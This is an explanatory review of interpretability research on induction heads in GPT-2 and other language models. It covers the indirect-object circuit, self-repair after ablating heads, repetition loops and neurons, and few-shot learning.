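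Two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained from scratch developed in a similar order. At step 1,500, information about the repeated name already made their choices worse, while the heads that would later suppress it had almost no effect. Dahiya and Blondin limit their detailed explanation to the Pythia models. Their results fit the idea that suppression develops to correct excessive copying, but the order alone doesn't prove this.

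### Choosing between two names

In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small uses induction heads for something other than predicting the next token. The intact model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3 per cent of cases, by an average of 3.56. To do this, it has to work out which name occurred twice and then copy the other one. *Interpretability in the Wild* traced the process through 26 heads:

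1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the token after it, "went". Two weaker induction heads, L5H8 and L5H9, also contribute.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up the information written there. They are L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. The S stands for "subject", the person giving the drink.
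3. The S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, so that these attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".
4. The name movers copy "Mary" and raise its logit.

The induction heads matter here because the S-inhibition heads use their output. Ordinary copying at the second "John" would favor "went", which doesn't help choose a name several tokens later. Merullo and colleagues describe the connections as composition, in which the information enters the S-inhibition heads through their values and then the name movers through their queries.

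GPT-2 small can favor the wrong name if both names occur twice. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence made it do so in 23 per cent of cases. The error rate was only 0.4 per cent when the added sentence contained another "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. These results support the idea that GPT-2 rejects a name because it has occurred before.

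### What the S-inhibition heads receive

An S-inhibition head could tell a name mover to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first occurred. To separate these signals, *Interpretability in the Wild* used patching, which inserts a component's output from a run on another sentence. The researchers patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences that had different names, or the same names in different places. The resulting lead of "Mary" over "John" was roughly

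$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. Similarly, $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the names trade places. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, GPT-2 preferred "John" by 3.16 logits.

The researchers then patched the induction and duplicate-token heads together. When the replacement outputs carried a different position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the fall was less than 8 per cent as large. So these earlier heads supply the position signal, which indicates which of the two names was repeated without identifying it directly.

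This experiment doesn't separate induction heads from duplicate-token heads. To separate them, the researchers ablated one group at a time within the 26-head circuit. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences with three different names, so that no name was repeated.

| Heads ablated within the circuit | Lead of the right name, in logits |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| Four induction heads | 0.97 |
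| Three duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| Two previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| Four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |

Ablating the induction heads removes 69 per cent of the lead, and ablating the duplicate-token heads removes 81 per cent. These shares total more than 100 per cent, so the two groups probably don't contribute independently. The figures may also exaggerate how much the full model needs each group, because the other 118 heads stayed at their averages in this test and could not compensate.

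The same task provides further evidence that GPT-2's induction heads depend on previous-token heads. The researchers changed only what earlier heads contributed to the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John". Changing the contributions of L4H11 and L2H2 clearly reduced the correct name's lead. A similar test on the induction heads' queries found no head with a significant effect. This favors K-composition over the position-based route through queries, at least in these sentences.

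### How the position signal could arise

Kissane and colleagues found that the position signal mainly indicates whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Their sparse autoencoder for layer 5 had three features that affected the choice of name, and all three seemed to represent this information. *Interpretability in the Wild* had left open what the signal contains, but suggested a less simple answer, that it mostly measures the distance between the two mentions of "John".

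They tested the idea without the autoencoder by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention. The replacement sentences had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, keeping only the name's position relative to "and". GPT-2 retained 93 per cent of the logit difference, measured relative to setting these outputs to zero. When the researchers instead changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43 per cent.

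These results rule out distance as the main signal, because the extra text changed the distance between the mentions. They don't show which heads provide the signal, since the patch replaced the output of all 24 heads in the two layers.

An induction head could supply part of this signal by copying in the usual way. In "John and Mary went to the store, John", it would attend from the second "John" to "and", the token after the first "John", while in "Mary and John went to the store, John", it would attend to "went". The output for "and" would indicate that the repeated name came first, even though "and" is not the token GPT-2 needs to predict. This would also explain why changing "and" to "alongside" disrupts the signal, but testing this explanation would require patching the induction heads alone.

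## Why does some copying survive when induction heads are removed?

Copying can survive an ablation for four reasons. Other heads may already copy the same token in parallel. Backup heads that normally contribute little may become active. Later components that normally suppress the copied token may suppress it less. Layer normalisation may also enlarge whatever signal remains. In Wang's experiments on GPT-2 small, ablating five heads destroyed 60.8 per cent of the induction gain and ablating 30 destroyed 94.7 per cent. These results are compatible with any mixture of the four causes. Most of the evidence that could distinguish these causes concerns name movers, the late heads that copy a name in the indirect-object task, rather than induction heads.

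### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, and the induction heads directly contribute 4 of that. The invented numbers below show what happens to the remaining 6 when we remove those heads.

| Explanation | Other contributions before | Other contributions after | Logit after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel copying | 6 from other heads | 6 | 6 | 0 |
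| Dormant backups | 6 from other heads, 0 from backups | 6 and 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Less opposition | 9 from other heads, −3 from suppressors | 9 and −1 | 8 | 2 |
| Normalisation | 6 from other heads | 6 × 1.1 | 6.6 | 0.6 |

The last column uses the definition that Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, gave for a single head:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

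Here DE is the head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later layers. If a head's direct effect falls by 4 but the logit falls by only 1, the self-repair is 3.

Parallel copying involves no self-repair, because the logit falls by the full 4 that the removed heads contributed. Copying survives only if the remaining 6 is still enough to beat the other tokens. Parallel copying and real compensation can't be told apart by measuring the induction gain. In GPT-2 medium, for example, the top five induction heads affect the gain more when 42 other heads are off. The 42 heads might compensate when the five are missing, or they might already add enough to the logit to hide the loss.

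Backups and suppressors both raise the logit after the ablation, so telling them apart requires knowing what they contributed before it.

### How researchers found self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* first reported backup name movers in GPT-2 small in 2022. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalling facts, such as which sport a player plays. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer often raised the logit of the model's top answer more than before, and late MLPs lowered it less. For the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

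Researchers suspected in 2022 that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, taught GPT-2 to compensate for removed heads. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because the Chinchilla model also compensates and was trained without it.

McGrath and colleagues also used a toy model to show why an ablation with no effect is ambiguous. A component writes $x$ and the rest of the model writes $f$, so the output is $x + f$. If $f$ always cancels what the component writes, the output is zero with or without the component. If $f$ is normally zero but supplies the missing $x$ after an ablation, the output is always $x$. The ablation doesn't change the output in either case, but the component's signal normally reaches the output only in the second.

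Rushing and Nanda studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts, in several model families including GPT-2. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted better without the head.

Some of the repair came from neurons in the last MLP layer that counteracted the head's output and did so less once the head was removed. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of the tokens with the most repair, so different prompts seem to involve different neurons.

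### How normalisation can imitate repair

Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, and the final layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no later component changes its output, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

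If a logit is 15, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.21. The logit loses 0.51 from the missing head but gains 0.30 from the rescaling. A 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than the head's share.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it. The effect on normalisation also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, zero ablation reduced the divisor on every token they examined, while resample ablation reduced it on 91 per cent.

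This kind of repair does little for the prediction. If a competing token has a logit of 14, the same rescaling adds 0.28 to it, so the right token's lead grows by only 0.02. The right token's lead is therefore a better measure of surviving copying than its logit alone.

Entropy neurons make it hard to separate normalisation from reduced opposition. Induction heads help activate these neurons on repeated text, so without the heads the neurons should shrink the logits less. A test that fixes the normalisation divisor would remove this effect, even though the effect begins with a change in the neurons' output.

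### Finding backups with conditional co-ablation

A fully dormant backup looks useless in the intact model, since ablating it changes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads. For a candidate $u$ and a removed set $\mathcal{S}$, the score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(\mathcal{S}) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid \mathcal{S}}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

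Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in all the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u \mid \mathcal{S}}$ is the change from ablating $u$ when $\mathcal{S}$ has already been removed. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change by its variance over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model, and averages this over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change because it doesn't affect the softmax output.

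For example, suppose the intact model gives two tokens a probability of one half each. Ablating a head normally lowers one of their logits by 0.2, a variance of 0.01. After $\mathcal{S}$ is removed, ablating the head lowers that logit by 1, a variance of 0.25, so the head's score is the difference, 0.24. A head that copies in parallel and has the same effect on the logits in both cases scores zero, even if the loss has become more sensitive to it.

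Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small's three main name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. They zeroed all three on 96 indirect-object prompts and measured how much the remaining heads directly favored the right name over the wrong one.

| Contribution to the right name's lead | Intact | Three name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
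| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Lead in the whole model, including MLPs | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Removing heads that directly supplied 2.52 of the model's lead reduced the lead by only 0.28. The backups were already partly active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57, and their contribution rose by 1.11 after the removal.

The other 133 heads made up as much of the difference. Their combined contribution rose by 1.16, changing from opposing the right name to supporting it. They include the copy-suppression heads L10H7 and L11H10, which have less to suppress when the name movers are off. Reduced opposition may therefore matter as much as the backup heads here.

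The co-ablation score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when scores came from ablating each head in the intact model. Its top eight heads included four of the eight known backups. Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth, damage caused and size of the change to the logits. The backups then ranked above other heads only about 40 per cent of the time, so the method doesn't just pick out heads that respond to any disturbance.

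To check that the backups' response helps, the researchers removed the name movers again while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57. It fell by a further 0.90 when they instead held the eight heads with the highest scores, so some heads outside the known backups also help compensate for the removal.

Removing the name movers and the backups together lowered the lead by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the effects of removing each group separately. About half of the original lead remained. Those eleven heads had directly contributed 3.09 in the intact model, more than the whole lead, so other components must also have compensated for their removal.

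### Do induction heads have backups?

Rushing and Nanda say that induction and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, but they describe this as anecdotal and give no measurements. They suggest that a model may always need these basic operations and so dedicate particular heads to them. Their definition of self-repair covers only direct effects on the logits. A previous-token head such as L4H11 works mainly through the keys of later heads, so the definition could miss another head taking over its job.

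Gong and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, removing the induction heads from the circuit for the indirect-object task lowered the right name's lead by 1.34, nearly five times as much as removing the three name movers. The model evidently compensates less well for the loss of these induction heads. But in this task, the induction heads signal which name occurred twice, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-2 compensates when it has to copy the next token.

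A second experiment used repeated random tokens. After removing the induction heads, the researchers held one remaining head at a time at its output from the intact model and measured how much worse the copying became:

$$\mathrm{repair}(u \mid \mathcal{S}) = m(\mathcal{S}\text{ removed}) - m(\mathcal{S}\text{ removed}, u\text{ held fixed})$$

For this test, $m$ is the log-probability of the repeated tokens. A head has positive repair if it responds helpfully to the removal, and a parallel head that doesn't respond has zero repair. The researchers then checked whether heads with high co-ablation scores also had high repair. They did the same for three other kinds of head, using the correct name's lead as $m$ for name movers and S-inhibition heads. Each figure below is an average over three versions of the test.

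| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Rank correlation between score and repair |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.030 |
| Average | 0.123 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The average correlation of 0.123 is weak, although its 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.047 to 0.201, excludes zero. For induction heads, the score accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the repair ranking. Heads that become more influential after the removal are slightly more likely to help keep the copying going, but the score would be a poor guide to which heads do so.

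The correlation also doesn't show how much copying the responding heads restored. The removed heads came from the indirect-object circuit, whose four induction heads include only two of Wang's top five, L5H5 and L6H9. The other three, L5H1, L7H2 and L7H10, were still running. They attend to the right token in the intact model, so GPT-2 small could have kept copying even if no dormant backup heads took over.

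Gong and colleagues also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, removing each model's four strongest induction heads and then ten more. Removing ten heads chosen by the co-ablation score reduced copying 1.9 to 22 times as much as removing ten random heads, with an average of 6.7 over model families. But a gradient-based method that scores heads only in the intact model did slightly better, with an average of 6.9. In three of the eight models, removing the next ten induction heads also reduced copying more than removing the ten chosen by co-ablation. If heads that were inactive before the first removal had carried most of the surviving copying, methods based only on the intact model should have missed them. These results fit parallel copying at least as well as they fit dormant backups.

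### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later components, which they call counterweights, always push against an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the push. They attribute most apparent self-repair to this effect rather than to a reaction to damage.

To test this, they vary the signal in steps instead of deleting it. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as two indirect-object sentences with the names exchanged. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the earlier component's activations on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ the activation on the partner prompt minus the activation on the current one. They set the activation to

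$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The dose $\lambda$ sets the component's activation. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation is normal, at $\lambda = -1$ it is the activation from the partner prompt, and at $\lambda = 0$ the component favors neither answer.

Ordinary ablations also apply a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose its size. Suppose the activation is 5 on one prompt and 1 on its partner, so the midpoint is 3 and $\Delta$ is −4. Setting the activation to zero then gives a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond a full swap. Replacing it with an average of 3.2 gives a dose of 0.1. The same ablation can give a very different dose on another prompt, which could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda observed.

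For a later component $r$, the dose equation is

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is how much $r$ helps the right answer. We measure it by replacing $r$'s output with its output on the partner prompt. The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. For example, two invented heads could be X, with $E = 0.1 - 0.5\lambda$, and Y, with $E = 0.3 - 0.25\lambda$.

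| Dose $\lambda$ | Contribution of X | Contribution of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.175 |
| 0 (neutral) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| −1 (full swap) | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Heads X and Y follow the same fixed rule at every dose. But a researcher who compared only the intact model with the neutral dose would see X switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it, and Y would look like a dormant backup that had become six times as active.

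Ahmad and colleagues developed the equation on neurons and parts of heads in four larger models that judged statements true or false, then tested it on whole heads in GPT-2 small. They varied the outputs of the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 over 300 pairs of indirect-object prompts and measured the circuit's ten heads in layers 10 and 11, which can read those outputs.

| Head | Role | Slope | Fits the equation? |
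|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Copy suppression | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Copy suppression | −0.035 | No, curved |
| L10H6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No, slope unclear |
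| L10H1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No, slope unclear |

All seven heads that fit the equation are counterweights. L10H7's slope is more than twice as large as the other six combined. It responds as copy suppression predicts. The new findings are that its response is roughly proportional and that several supposed backups respond in the same way, but less strongly.

L11H10's curved response seems to come from L10H7, which lies between it and the name movers. When the researchers varied L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

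The fits used only three doses. At two more doses between those three, 38 of the 40 measurements fell within two standard errors of the predicted lines, and the other two were from L10H7. This shows that the responses are smooth, but other smooth curves might fit as well or better. The list of heads also depends somewhat on the measurement at the intact dose. Without it, two of the seven heads no longer pass the test, and a head in layer 8, which cannot read the name movers' output, passes.

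### Comparing the two accounts

In both accounts, later heads contribute more after an ablation, but the accounts differ on whether that response is already present in the intact model. A counterweight should respond to even a slight weakening of the signal, while a true backup could stay inactive until most of the signal is gone.

Gong and colleagues' own data on partial removal suggest that the backups act more like counterweights. The team scaled down the three name movers in four equal steps and measured how much further the correct name's lead fell when they also ablated a backup.

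| Share of name movers' output removed | Lead of the right name | Further fall from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 0.104 |

The backups' effect grows almost linearly, by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step. These figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so the growth could look linear even if each head switched on suddenly, at a different point on each prompt.

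L10H6 fits the counterweight account less well. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no clear response in the same head. The studies measured different things, but the difference between their interventions could also matter. Swapping changes which name the name movers favor, while deleting their outputs also removes whatever those outputs have in common on both prompts. A head that responds to the absence of any name-moving signal would react to deletion but not to swapping. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out heads that activate only after an ablation.

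The studies also seem to disagree about normalisation.

| Study | Intervention | Models | Effect of normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of single heads | Several families, including GPT-2 | Offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero ablation of three name movers | GPT-2 small | About 19% of the growth in backups' scores |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swapping a signal in steps | Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | At most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights checked |

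These percentages are shares of different quantities, so they can differ. Gong and colleagues obtained theirs by fixing the divisor in every layer normalisation at its value from the intact run. The backups kept 81 per cent of their growth. The ranking of backups improved from 94 to 98 per cent because the other heads' scores fell. Normalisation therefore contributes to the apparent repair of name movers but doesn't explain most of it.

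The 4.5 per cent limit doesn't apply to ordinary ablation, which deletes a signal. A swap replaces one signal with another, so it doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues say that a study using deletion would still have to control for normalisation.

The evidence that several induction heads copy in parallel is clearer than the evidence for either account of self-repair. GPT-2 small has several heads that attend to the right token at the same time, and copying in GPT-2 medium and large barely depends on the top five induction heads. L10H7 lowers the copied token's logit on repeated text, so copying probably also survives partly because this head lowers the logit less when induction heads are removed. But neither study measured how L10H7 or any other individual head responds when induction heads gradually stop copying.

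### A graded test on induction heads

An experiment on GPT-2 small could measure this with pairs of random-token prompts. The prompts in each pair would be identical except that the first A is followed by B in one and by C in the other. Both would end at the second A. A researcher would move the outputs of the top five induction heads at the last position, in small steps, from their values on the B prompt to their values on the C prompt. After each step, the researcher would record B's lead over C and the contribution of every later head and MLP.

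In a second series, the researcher would move the same outputs towards their average over many prompts, which would weaken the copying signal without favouring another token. The table shows each account's predictions for this series, using invented numbers for the contributions to B's lead.

| Induction signal left | Parallel head | Counterweight | Backup with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
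| 75% | 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Full ablation provides only the first and last rows, so the rows in between are needed to distinguish a proportional response from a threshold. The researcher would have to examine them prompt by prompt, because averaging could hide a threshold. Comparing the two series would also show whether some heads respond to a missing signal but not to a wrong one, as L10H6 may do.

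Repeating every step with the normalisation divisors fixed would remove the effect of rescaling. The researcher could then find which responses preserve copying by holding the responding heads and neurons at their outputs from the intact model and checking whether B's lead falls further.

The same test would be especially informative in GPT-2 medium, where copying remains good without the top five induction heads. If the other heads simply copy in parallel, B's lead should fall by the full amount those five heads directly contributed, even though B remains the most likely next token. If the lead fell by less with the divisors fixed, that would mean later components had compensated.

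## What happens to the model's text and other abilities when copying is weakened?

In an independent research project, ablating the six strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small made the model's text more repetitive. We might expect the opposite, because language models often get stuck repeating a phrase, and induction heads seem well suited to keeping such a loop going. Each new copy of the phrase gives them another match.

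### More repetition in GPT-2 small

The project used a local repetition rate, which is the fraction of tokens in a 20-token window that repeat an earlier token in that window, averaged over several windows. For example, if each word is one token, three of the nine tokens in "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran" are repeats, so the rate is 0.33.

Ablating the top six induction heads raised the repetition rate by 0.3065 on average, or about six extra repeats in every 20 tokens. Ablating randomly chosen heads of other kinds lowered it by 0.0170. The increase was largest with about four heads ablated and then shrank, perhaps because the text became too disordered to repeat. Most heads made little difference when ablated alone. GPT-2 medium also became more repetitive, but by less.

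The comparison with random heads is the best evidence in the project. A stricter control would match the random heads to the induction heads by layer, as Wang's controls did. The project also reports that restoring the induction heads' original outputs in the ablated model removed 96.5 per cent of the increase. This adds little evidence, because restoring the outputs undoes the ablation, so we would expect a figure near 100 per cent for any set of heads whose removal changed the text.

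It is also hard to tell from the rate what kind of repetition increased. The rate doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, so reusing "the" counts as much as repeating part of a sentence. A loop of 25 different tokens would score zero in a 20-token window. GPT-2 small could therefore have repeated more single words and short phrases while producing fewer long loops.

In the example that prompted the project, the ablation seems to have affected more than copying. GPT-2 small normally continues "The capital of India is" with "home", but after the ablation it continued with "India". The last token, "is", does not appear earlier in the prompt, so the induction heads had no exact match to copy from. They may have contributed through inexact matches, or the ablation may have removed average outputs that later layers rely on.

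### Loops that need no copying

A model can loop without using any text before the current token. Suppose it predicts each token from the current one alone and uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Every token then has one fixed successor, so the text starts looping as soon as any token occurs a second time. If "of" leads to "the", "the" to "end" and "end" to "of", the model writes "of the end of the end of the end" forever.

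Even if we assigned the successors at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of $V = 50{,}257$ tokens, the first repeat would come after about

$$\sqrt{\pi V / 2} \approx 280$$

tokens on average. It would come much sooner in a realistic model, because the most likely successors are mostly common words.

A model that uses only the last $k$ tokens starts looping once the same $k$ tokens recur in the same order. Such a repeat is less likely to happen by chance when $k$ is larger. Ablating induction heads removes one of GPT-2's main ways of using distant text, so the ablated model may behave more like a model with a small $k$ and loop more easily, even though it copies less well. This could explain the result in GPT-2 small, but the project did not test it.

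Weaker suppression of copying is a less likely explanation for the increase in repetition. The copy-suppression head L10H7 and the entropy neuron 2378 both make GPT-2 less confident on repeated text, and both should become less active when induction heads are off. McDougall and colleagues found that, across several kinds of model, heads that suppress names in the indirect-object task also tend to lower the right token's logit on repeated random text, so such heads could reduce repetition in general. But if they become less active only because there is less copying to suppress, this should offset part of the loss of copying, not raise repetition above its original level. The project also found that the entropy of GPT-2's predictions rose slightly when several heads were off, so overconfidence probably wasn't the cause.

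### Repetition neurons

Neurons can also contribute to loops. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for them in four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, none of them GPT-2. They had each model generate 1,000 texts in which a sequence of 10 tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. For each neuron $n$, they then calculated

$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n^{\,\text{after}} - \bar a_n^{\,\text{before}}$$

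where the two terms are the neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens after the repetition began and the 30 tokens before it. They called the neurons with the largest differences repetition neurons. The last layer had more of them than any other layer, and there was a second, smaller peak in the intermediate layers.

To test whether these neurons cause loops, the researchers took 100 new looping texts for each model and set the neurons' activations to zero from the point where the loop had begun. Up to 25 per cent fewer texts looped, or 35 per cent with the best settings. They also added 1 to the neurons' activations in texts that did not loop, and many of these began to repeat. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence about a kitchen sink and then started repeating sentences from before the intervention. The neurons seem to promote copying of earlier text, not just the choice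 of common words.

Changing random neurons also stopped some loops and started others, though less often. Some of these changes result from how the researchers chose the texts. If every text loops before the intervention, the number of loops can only fall, and almost any disturbance might lower it. Similarly, the number can only rise if no text loops beforehand. The effect of the repetition neurons is therefore the difference between the change they cause and the change random neurons cause.

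Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30 per cent of the repetition problem and leave the cause of the other 70 per cent open. Induction heads are an obvious candidate, but their locations matched those of the neurons only loosely. In Gemma-2B, both peaked in the middle of the model and again near the end. The locations did not match strongly in the Pythia and Llama models.

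In GPT-2 small, the method would need an extra step to separate the neurons that promote loops from those that respond to them. Neuron 2378 could have a high $\Delta_n$ even though it makes GPT-2 less confident.

### Ablating heads and neurons together

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) ablated both kinds of component in Llama-3.1-8B. The study took 100 looping texts and zeroed components from the point where each loop began. Ablating the top 3 per cent of induction heads, about 31 heads, sharply reduced the number of loops, but ablating more heads brought some of the repetition back. Ablating random heads also reduced repetition to some extent, as we would expect because all the texts looped to begin with.

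This result differs from the one in GPT-2 small, where ablating induction heads increased repetition. But Doan and colleagues tested whether induction heads keep an existing loop going, while the GPT-2 project measured repetition in ordinary continuations. Induction heads could sustain loops and still help a model avoid starting them. Running Doan's test on GPT-2 would show whether the difference comes from the model or from the choice of texts. It would be better to ablate heads for this test than to delete two directions, as Wang did, because the deletion does much more damage to ordinary text.

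Doan and colleagues found that the effect also depended on which layers the neurons were in. Ablating 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers cut the number of loops by up to 40 per cent, but lowered translation quality by 3.6 to 12 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares a translation with a human one. Ablating 250 in the middle layers also reduced loops, and never lowered BLEU by more than 0.8 points. So at least in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating repetition neurons can reduce looping without switching off the induction heads.

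### Two kinds of loop

Loops that look the same can depend on different parts of a model. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences and let it continue by greedy decoding. About 82 per cent of the continuations ended in a loop. The researchers then put each looping phrase twice in a new prompt, which made the model repeat the phrase without the original text before it.

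They estimated each head's contribution by translating its output into token predictions and comparing the token that would continue the loop with the most likely alternative. In the prompted loops, a few heads strongly promoted the repetition, most had almost no effect, and some counteracted it more with every cycle. In the natural loops, many heads promoted the repetition somewhat and none clearly counteracted it.

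Two heads, L4H4 and L9H9, contributed to both kinds of loop. In the natural loops, they reached full strength only in the second cycle, once the text contained two copies of the phrase. This suggests that something else can start a loop and copying can then take over. Similarly, the model's confidence on prompts was low at first and rose mainly after the second cycle. The recall studies also found that a single repeat is weak evidence that a whole passage will recur.

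The two kinds of loop also responded differently to sampling, which picks the next token at random from the most likely ones. With several copies of the phrase already in the prompt, the prompted loops mostly kept the same words. The natural loops tended to continue with different words.

Loops may therefore survive the loss of induction heads, since a loop that many heads support may not need any particular one. But Mahaut and Franzon only measured the heads' contributions and didn't ablate them, so they did not show that the natural loops would continue without induction heads. We also can't assume that GPT-2 small has both kinds, because it is between the two Pythia models in size, and the smaller one, Pythia-70M, relied on the same two heads for both types of prompt. Pythia-70M looped in 98.9 per cent of cases.

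### Less repetition after Hapax training

Training a model to copy less seems to reduce loops. Şahin and colleagues had their Hapax model and the ordinary version continue 20-token openings for up to 128 tokens, and another language model rated the results for fluency. It rated 84 per cent of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent. The Hapax model produced somewhat fluent text 70 per cent more often. In the paper's examples, the ordinary model soon starts repeating itself, while the Hapax model continues the story.

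This result fits the original expectation better than the GPT-2 result does. But Hapax training probably also teaches the model to avoid some repetition, which ablation can't do, and the test measured fluency instead of counting loops.

### Learning a task from examples

Induction heads might also matter for few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". It can't copy that answer because the word isn't in the prompt, but it could use the earlier pairs to determine what kind of word to produce.

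Function-vector heads are the main alternative explanation. They carry a compact representation of the task, such as "name the capital". To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task, then replace one head's output with its average on correct prompts. The head's score is

$$S_{FV} = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{head replaced}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

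A high score means that the head's output can tell the model which task to perform even when the examples do not.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, including GPT-2, on 19 tasks with 10 examples in each prompt. Ablating function-vector heads generally lowered accuracy more, and the gap was wider in larger models. In the smallest, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the two ablations had similar effects.

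In most of the models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, so ablating many induction heads also removes some heads that represent the task. When the researchers left the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with over a billion parameters did about as little harm as ablating random heads. GPT-2 XL is the only GPT-2 model that large. In the smaller ones, induction heads may still contribute independently.

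An earlier study, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached a different conclusion. Blocking the induction pattern in just 1 per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered performance by more than 17 per cent on two tasks that involved classifying word pairs, such as a fruit followed by an animal, even with ten examples in the prompt. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern did more harm than ablating the heads completely, perhaps because the blocking method, attention knockout, adds noise.

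Differences between the tasks can explain part of the disagreement. To classify a new pair, a model can look for a similar pair in the examples and copy its label, which is close to ordinary induction. Naming Egypt's capital, by contrast, requires an answer that is not in the prompt.

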